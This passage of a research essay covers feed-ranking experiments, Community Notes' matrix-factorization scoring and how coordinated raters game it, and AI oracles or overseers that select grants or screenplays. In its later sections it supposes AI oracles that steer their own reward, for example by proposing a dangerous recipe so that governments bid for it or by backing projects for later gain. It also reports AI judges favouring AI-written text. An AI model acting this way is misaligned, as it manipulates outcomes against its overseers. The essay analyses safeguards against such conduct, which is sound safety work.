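People became slightly more trusting of others in general. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Even Add News didn't improve people's scores on a news quiz.

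Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. This index combined questions about whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The largest declines came from Add News (0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064 SD). The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that more news about the other party may be "just kind of a downer", and admits that it never properly tested the rankers on users beforehand. The ranker that moved toxic posts down reduced polarization without a significant decline in experience.

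Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19. The team doesn't know why X was different. Diverse Approval was the exception and reduced time on X.

This trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. The researchers also tested ten main outcomes. Even if the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one result passed the usual 5% threshold. But four of the five rankers were designed mainly to reduce polarization, and Piccardi's team had already found a similar effect, so luck is not the most likely explanation.

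Three of the rankers added posts that the platform hadn't chosen, so their effects may come from a different pool of posts as well as a different target. The two Uprank rankers better isolate the effect of the order. They moved each post by an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

The Meta experiments of 2020, which were larger, found no change in polarization. The Challenge team thinks the most likely reason is that those experiments tested different changes, such as a chronological feed or fewer posts from like-minded sources. Neither change selects for posts that are fair to the other side. A chronological feed, for example, ranks posts only by time, so it treats an insult and a thoughtful argument the same way.

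### How Community Notes scores agreement

Bridging-based ranking favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree. Its largest test is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. Users write short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then decides which notes everyone sees.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method, which is called matrix factorization. Picture a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Nearly all the cells are blank, because nobody rates more than a tiny share of the notes. The algorithm looks for a few numbers for each rater and each note that reproduce the existing ratings as closely as possible:

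predicted rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + (f_rater × f_note)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_rater is how generous this rater is compared with others. The two f values are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm estimates them from who agrees with whom, and raters aren't asked about their politics. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of their f values is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note's score is its intercept, i_note, which is the approval left over after accounting for generosity and viewpoint.

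Suppose eight raters are on the left (f = −1) and two are on the right (f = +1). To keep the arithmetic simple, assume μ + i_rater = 0.3 for every rater.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from the right | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average of all ten ratings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Viewpoint of the note (f_note) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Score (i_note) | 0.20 | 0.45 |

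For a rater on the left, Note A's predicted rating is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1, which matches the table. For a rater on the right it is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Note A wins on a plain average because most of the raters are on the left. But to be shown publicly, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, so only Note B qualifies.

An ordinary recommender could use the same numbers for the opposite target, showing Note A to the eight people on the left, who like it better. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) contrasts recommenders, which serve people the items closest to their own position, with bridging, which rewards agreement across positions.

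Bridging also did better than simple voting in an early survey. Twitter had previously chosen notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, and people who saw those notes were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization, the bridging method, were 41% less likely to agree. The researchers used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, so the winner's result was probably inflated by luck, an effect called the optimizer's curse. A later survey, which included some notes with lower scores, found a 26% reduction. In a live test, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

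### Why most notes never appear

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that only about 9% of notes on X become public, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta has adopted X's algorithm for a similar system and publishes about 6% of notes. By the time a note appears, most people who will ever see the post have usually seen it.

Part of the delay is deliberate. The algorithm penalizes large intercepts, to avoid publishing a note on the strength of a few lucky ratings. Laprevotte shows that the penalty works like about nine extra ratings that give the note no support:

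score = average support × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of real ratings, and average support is what remains of them after subtracting the effects of generosity and viewpoint. The example above left this penalty out. Note B's average support is 0.45, so with ten ratings its score is really only 0.24. It would need 72 ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40. A note with an average support of 0.6 would need 18.

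Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the core algorithm's other conditions, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Of the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day. So disagreement alone doesn't explain the low publication rate.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X has already published, with some added safeguards. In a replay of 857,256 recent notes, this rule added nearly 36,000 to the 92,000 that X had published. Raters whom X had shown notes at random found 86% of the additions helpful, about the same as for the notes that only X's rule chose. However, the rule would make it easier to push a bad note through. Five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted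 published, up from 4.0%. The rule would also make it harder to block a note, and one account would succeed 5.6% of the time, down from 24.4%.

Slow selection can also shrink the pool of authors. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of authors who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. Authors whose notes never appear are less likely to continue.

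### Faking agreement

Truong and colleagues also ran the algorithm on simulated raters. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful ones. When each rater rated only a small share of the notes, as on X, it missed more than 40%, even though every rater was honest. The researchers then added raters who marked down any note they thought was helpful. Once these bad raters made up about 12% of the total, the filter for unreliable raters stopped working, because they had shifted the consensus it relied on. From that point on, every note the system published was unhelpful.

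The tipping point depends on how the simulated people behave, so it may be quite different on X. But real users do try to get notes rated unhelpful. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate one note as unhelpful. The note already had "helpful" status, and lost it about a day later. The timing suggests that the subscribers' votes made the difference, but doesn't prove it. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals.

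Opponents can also fake the agreement that bridging is meant to detect. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, found that coordinated groups could push up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings each. X has since added defences. Faking agreement is still harder than inflating a count of likes, because the group has to appear to come from both sides.

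Even when raters agree honestly, they can represent too narrow a range of views. X describes each rater's viewpoint with a single number, which may work well enough in a country with two main parties. Elsewhere, people may divide by language, religion and caste as well as politics. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026 by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warned that majority groups could agree on a note that is misleading or harmful to a minority. For instance, supporters of two rival parties from the same ethnic majority might both approve a false claim about migrants, and the algorithm could count that as agreement across a divide.

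### Whether better targets would last

Software also has to measure compassion and cross-party approval through proxies. Some of the Challenge's proxies failed before any author could exploit them. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly picked up comment length, and one for profanity because it too often flagged constructive posts. Diverse Approval relied on a language model's estimates of what an average Republican and an average Democrat would value, and its designers had not systematically checked those estimates.

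A platform that used such a target would also optimize for it harder than the browser extension did. The extension mostly reordered a few dozen posts, while a platform can search thousands for the highest-scoring ones. If the classifier rewards personal stories and gentle language, the top of the feed could fill with posts from supplement sellers that open with a story about a sick relative.

The Challenge team expects the opposite, that a platform-wide change would have larger benefits than their experiment, because politicians and journalists would start writing for the new ranker and less polarized users would share less polarizing posts. This is plausible, given how readily publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's 2018 formula. But authors adapt to what a ranker measures, so the benefit depends on how hard it is to score well without being constructive. Authors had no reason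 to try this in these experiments, since the new rankers reached only a few thousand people.

People have tried hard to game Community Notes for years. The notes it shows are useful on the whole, but X has had to keep adding defences, and the system's caution leaves many helpful notes unpublished. A feed would be harder to protect in one respect, because it has to fill every place, while Community Notes can leave a post without a note.

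### Who would choose the target

Piccardi's experiment shows why the choice of target matters. A government that wanted citizens to hate the opposition could use the same software with the target reversed. Even well-meant targets involve political judgments, such as counting opposition to bipartisanship as one of eight warning signs.

One answer is to let users decide what their feed is ranked for. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a language model to label the values in each post, then combined the labels using weights that users set. The design resembles X's weighted sum, with values in place of predicted clicks. In two experiments, 141 and 250 participants saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed and tried to pick the one that matched their values. They could tell the difference, though this became harder as they adjusted more values at once.

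The new order was almost unrelated to X's. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06, so the two feeds agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time. The experiments didn't test whether people were happier or better informed with such a feed. User control can also work against bridging. For example, the feed that Milli's team built from people's stated preferences removed posts by the other political side.

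Most platforms would still have to agree to any of this, and the results on engagement are encouraging but inconclusive. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in reposts or likes, yet people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A fall of more than a third could be chance in a study of this size, but it could also be a real loss. A platform like Kuaishou, which found a 0.131% rise in watch time worth reporting, would want a much more precise estimate. In the earlier browser experiment, hiding toxic posts cut time on Facebook by 9%.

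Burton and colleagues think regulation may be necessary, since platforms may resist rankings that threaten their business. Some members of the Challenge team are instead building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps that would let users choose or create feeds with such rankings.

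## How far the lessons apply to AI overseers that only select

A foundation that pays for medical research could use AI much as X uses its ranker. Suppose 40 teams submit proposals every three months, an AI picks ten, and the foundation funds them. This AI would be a selection-only overseer, and something similar already exists. According to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), the Spanish funder La Caixa uses language models to find proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and human experts quickly check these before La Caixa rejects them.

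The table compares the imaginary foundation's overseer with a feed like X's.

| Condition | Feed | Overseer | Overseer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Thousands of posts, mostly unvetted | 40 proposals that experts can read in full | Better |
| Number of choices | 35 places at each visit | Ten grants every three months | Better |
| Reward horizon | Mostly seconds to days | Months to years | Worse |
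| Personalization | A separate ranking for each user | One list for everyone | Better |
| Authors' adaptation | Constant feedback | Rare feedback, but much more money at stake | Unclear |
| Effect of the choice on the outcome | Displaying a post brings replies | Only funded projects can succeed | Worse |
| Ranker's ability | Predicts reactions to one post at a time | Could plan far ahead | Worse if the target is flawed |

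The overseer's main advantage over a recommender feed is that it selects from a small pool. Experts can vet 40 proposals assuming the AI will pick the worst ten, which nobody can do for a feed. They also have to be stricter than they would be with posts, because a careless virus experiment could kill people.

Picking ten proposals from 40 gives the overseer about 850 million options, or 30 bits, so it would need about thirteen rounds to match the 380 bits of a single 35-post feed. But experts can't check 850 million combinations either, and a combination can be dangerous even when every item in it is safe. An entry in *Contest* proposed giving an oracle a list of chemical elements and compounds and letting it name up to seven, with percentages, as the recipe for a new material. Its users would then auction the rights, and the oracle's reward would rise with the price. Someone replied that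 the oracle would invent something obviously dangerous, so that governments would bid against each other to keep it out of rival hands. With 1,000 substances on the list, there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ ways to pick seven, so a chemist could approve every substance without considering the recipe the oracle picks.

Delayed results are harder to deal with. If each project takes three years, the overseer will make about twelve rounds of choices before the first results arrive. That breaks the rule that an oracle must receive its reward before it answers another question. The foundation could instead reward the AI immediately, based on a panel's opinion of its picks, but then the AI would learn to pick proposals that impress panels.

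A single public list of ranked grant applications can't be tailored to each reader's weaknesses, and anyone can inspect it, whereas a feed is normally seen by only one person. The AI could still learn the tastes of the few officials who read its list. Applicants get feedback only once a round, while an author on X sees likes within minutes. However, a grant may pay someone's salary for years, and applicants can test drafts on a similar AI before they submit.

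Funding a project also makes it more likely to succeed, and the foundation never learns what the 30 rejected teams would have achieved. A feed has a milder version of this problem because a platform can show a post to some users, withhold it from others, and compare the results the same day.

A more capable ranker recognizes good proposals more reliably, but it is also more likely to find the one proposal in 40 that would score well because of a scoring error.

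### Feeds don't make plans

Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, argued that work on feeds would help with much more capable AI. Intelligence agencies and companies constantly try to manipulate large feeds, which makes feeds an excellent test of whether a system can withstand manipulation. Researchers also find out quickly whether a remedy works. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that getting recommenders to serve users' values would solve 1–10% of the same problem for artificial general intelligence, but they could imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%.

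A critic in the discussion objected that the larger problem is hard because a dangerous AI would act deliberately and make plans in new situations, and that recommenders do neither. Vendrov replied that a small but growing share of recommenders use reinforcement learning and can carry out complex new sequences of actions towards a goal. The critic doubted this and thought most such systems simply repeat what worked before.

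The critic was probably right about most feeds. X's ranker scores each post separately, and even the long-horizon rankers now in use have shown no sign of making elaborate plans. Company incentives also explain some of what feeds do, since a platform that sells advertising has a reason to maximize the time users spend on it that a medical foundation doesn't have.

But selection pressure doesn't require intent. LessWrong's recommendation engine found the most clickbait-like posts in the archive without being designed to annoy readers. Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse apply even when the selector has no goals, so the foundation would face them too. Vendrov and Nixon point out that platforms optimize for what is easy to measure and improve, and a foundation that counts publications because they are easy to count is doing the same.

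A feed can't show whether a capable AI would recommend a harmless-looking project because it expects to gain from it in five years. This is why Vendrov and Nixon worried about false confidence. People used to well-behaved feeds might hand more decisions to AI, even though the methods that made those feeds safe could stop working on more capable systems. So feeds are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a simple ranker goes wrong with a certain target, a stronger one with the same target probably will too, but a safeguard that works on a feed may fail against an AI that can plan around it.

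In October 2021, a note was added to the post to concede that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". The later experiments on X provide better evidence, though most of the effects were small.

### Ranking screenplays

One entrant in the 2019 oracle contest wanted to increase public support for research into dramatically extending human life. People would commission several screenplays for a film on the subject, and the oracle would rank them by expected impact. The users would then try to get the film made and reward the oracle according to box office receipts or the change in opinion polls. The entrant had earlier submitted a similar idea for a counterfactual oracle, but that oracle might have slipped in subversive messages. Having people write the screenplays reduced that risk, though the film might have less impact.

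Suppose there are eight screenplays. A few readers can get through all of them in a week, and the oracle can't add a word, so the proposal meets the condition that the list be short enough for people to vet. A full ranking has 40,320 possible orders, so it can carry about 15 bits of information. The users need only one winner, so they should ask for that instead of a ranking, which limits the answer to 3 bits.

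The reward breaks the other conditions. A film can take years to make, and the oracle shouldn't answer other questions until the results are known. Its answer also determines the outcome, so the question fails the "top answer preserving" test from Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). If the oracle gives no answer, nobody makes a film and all eight screenplays earn nothing. If it names one, only that one can earn anything, so the users never learn whether another would have done better. A studio that trusts the oracle might also spend more on advertising the film the oracle chose.

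Box office receipts are a poor measure of public support. A thriller about a tyrant who rules for 300 years might sell the most tickets and turn its audience against the research. Polls come closer to measuring support but are too imprecise. If 5% of adults see the film and it wins over one viewer in ten, support rises by half a percentage point. To tell that rise from chance, pollsters would have to question about 77,000 people before the film and another 77,000 after it. Even then, news of a medical breakthrough could have produced the same rise.

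The oracle would get the most reward for picking the screenplay that changes the most minds, by whatever means, and a more precise poll would make this problem worse. The winner might be a screenplay with a moving but false claim that a cure for ageing is five years away. The fact that people wrote all eight screenplays doesn't prevent this, because people also write propaganda, and the oracle would be looking for the most effective piece.

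A safer version could work like this:

1. Independent doctors and editors read all eight screenplays and remove any that contain false medical claims or that they would not want the public to see. Nobody may change a screenplay after that.
2. The oracle names one of the remaining screenplays, and a random device picks another.
3. A director films a 20-minute excerpt from each on the same budget, without knowing which one the oracle named.
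4. Researchers show each excerpt to 1,000 randomly assigned people. Two weeks later, they test how well the viewers understand the case for and against the research, and whether they feel misled after reading a fact sheet.
5. The oracle's reward is the difference between the two groups' scores. The users then shut it down.
6. People decide whether to make either film.

The comparison with a random pick works as it does in Armstrong's example of the AI safety projects. Since neither the director nor the viewers know what the oracle said, its answer no longer affects which screenplay would score best. The reward also arrives within months.

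The redesign requires filming two excerpts before anyone knows whether there will be a film, and a good excerpt doesn't guarantee a good film. It also changes the aim. Viewers who understand the arguments may decide they oppose life extension, which is not what the entrant wanted.

### How well AI judges human work

Thelwall and colleagues asked six small and medium-sized language models to score 2,267 recent UK grant applications. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the average scores of human reviewers and 0.17 with those of the funding panels. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means the model and the reviewers would put two randomly chosen applications in the same order about 59% of the time.

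The reviewers didn't agree much with each other either. The correlation between two individual reviewers was 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the model and an individual reviewer. Panel members agreed with each other more (0.38), and the model agreed with them much less (0.14). The model saw only two sections of each application, and confidentiality rules kept the researchers from using the strongest models.

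AI judges seem better at spotting weak work than at finding the best. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares three models with human reviewers on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none reproduced the human distinction between papers accepted as posters and those chosen for talks. An overseer that picks ten winners from 40 good proposals has to make that finer distinction. The funder La Caixa uses a system that only has to find the weakest proposals, and *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes La Caixa as apparently the first funder to adopt such a system.

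Adding more AI judges may help less than it seems. In Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. In real ICLR reviews, human scores were higher for an accepted paper than for a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. Part of that gap may arise because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of more scores is more reliable.

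Wording can also sway an AI judge. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 504 ICLR papers in a confident and a cautious style without changing the scientific content. All six AI reviewers they tested preferred the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident version the higher score for 40% of papers and the cautious version for 6%. It would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. Sonnet's scores also agreed best with human reviewers' scores, so good overall agreement doesn't rule out this bias.

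The cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedging words as the originals. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Most authors would therefore gain little from sounding bolder, but those who hedge heavily, such as an engineer who lists every uncertainty in a flood plan, risk lower scores.

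### A preference for AI-written text

AI judges may also favour AI-written text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would choose. Human research assistants were given the same choices without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group preferred the item that GPT-4 had described.

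| Item | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Research papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The gap was smaller with descriptions by GPT-3.5, an older model, and disappeared for films. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. The models also tended to pick whichever description came first, which GPT-4 did for 73% of films. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, but this habit can still make a preference look weaker than it is. If a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and the AI-written one in 90% of the remaining cases, it picks AI text only 58% of the time overall.

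Critics suggested that AI text might simply communicate better. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that they count as bias only the amount by which an AI's preference for AI text exceeds that of humans. They suggest a halo effect, in which an AI treats a familiar style as evidence that the product itself is better.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found a similar preference in hiring. The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had several models write new versions. Most models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés,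 so a 20% chance would rise to 25–32%. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or adding the votes of smaller models that are worse at recognizing their own text, reduced the preference by 17–63%.

The evidence from complete research papers is weaker. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from AI conferences. At ICLR, reviewers who had used AI scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, but scored other papers only 0.25 points higher. This gap of 0.38 points shrank to 0.10, which could be chance, when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones, so this leniency could look like favouritism towards AI-assisted papers.

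These results can be reconciled. Laurito's and Xu's teams compared two versions of the same item that differed almost only in wording. Research papers differ in much more than wording, so a preference for AI prose may rarely decide the outcome. It could still matter when an overseer chooses between two almost equally good proposals.

In another test, *FundingClaw* (2026) found no sign that models inflate scores for their own work. Three models scored their own and each other's grant proposals, and their rankings agreed closely. But the test included only AI-written proposals, so it can't show whether the models would favour them over human-written ones.

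### Safeguards and their costs

The foundation could combine several safeguards, each aimed at a different failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short vetted list | A dangerous option in the pool | Experts' time, and good options left off the list |
| Random choice among good options | Hard selection on a flawed score | Lower expected quality |
| Reward from unread answers | Answers that influence their own reward | Very little feedback |
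| Frozen pool | Authors who write for the AI | No new ideas |
| Separate human approval | Bad choices that people can recognize | Delay and reviewers' time |
| Outcome audits | A target that leads to bad results | Money for comparison projects, and long waits |

Vetting and random choice both limit expected harm, however capable the AI is. Thelwall and colleagues note that some funders already choose at random among all the proposals that pass an initial review, partly to save reviewers' time and prevent favouritism.

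Picking at random from the top ten proposals sacrifices little quality when the AI is a poor judge. Suppose it ranks 100 proposals, and its scores have a correlation of 0.26 with true quality. The top proposal will be 0.65 SD better than average, and a random pick from the top ten will be 0.45 SD better. With a correlation of 0.8, the figures are 2.0 and 1.4. Random choice therefore sacrifices more quality as the AI gets better, and a funder may be tempted to drop the safeguard just as hard selection becomes more powerful.

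Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the reward from unread answers with a simple program that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast raised a company's profit, so a company that would have earned 6 without one earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The program learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn without a published forecast, so the forecasts it published were too low. This wouldn't matter for choosing a company, since publishing a correct forecast of those earnings raised every company's profit by 30% and left their order unchanged.

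The delay is a bigger problem. One contest entry adapted the method to choices from a list. In the rare rounds when a random device hides the AI's answer, people carry out a randomly chosen option and reward the AI only if it had named that option. If the foundation's AI named one favourite out of 40, and the device hid one answer in ten, the AI would be rewarded on average once in 400 rounds, or once a century. The method suits quick, cheap decisions much better than research grants.

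Freezing the pool means closing submissions before applicants know how the AI judges them. This works only once, because by the next round applicants have seen the winners and can copy them, as the simulated authors in CHASE did. Baumann and colleagues found that automatic rewriting raised papers' AI scores by 0.45 points on average without improving the science, and made the papers more alike. A foundation could avoid this by refusing all new proposals, but it would soon run out of proposals worth funding.

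Human approval works only if people see enough to disagree with the AI. If they check just the ten winners, they won't notice an excellent proposal among the 30 rejected. La Caixa's experts check the proposals that the AI marks for rejection, which protects against that mistake but still leaves the choice of winners to the usual process.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a conference, AAAI-26, where an AI wrote a review of each of 22,977 papers but gave no scores or recommendations, and people made every decision. This is the opposite of what selection-only proposals recommend. In a survey, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably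 have noticed. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely than human ones to overemphasize minor issues, a fault that matters more in a system that chooses than in one that only advises. The survey was voluntary, so the figures may not represent everyone.

Outcome audits compare what the AI chose with a random sample of what it rejected. They can reveal a poor target, but they are slow to reveal rare disasters and can't undo the harm they find. If one grant in 200 leads to serious harm, the foundation would have to follow about 600 grants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At ten grants a quarter, that would take 15 years.

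The foundation can test for some biases much sooner. Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend giving an AI reviewer differently worded versions of the same paper and checking whether its scores change. AAAI's reviews cost less than a dollar each, and at that price a test with 500 pairs of proposals would cost less than $1,000. The foundation could run it before the AI has any say over grants.
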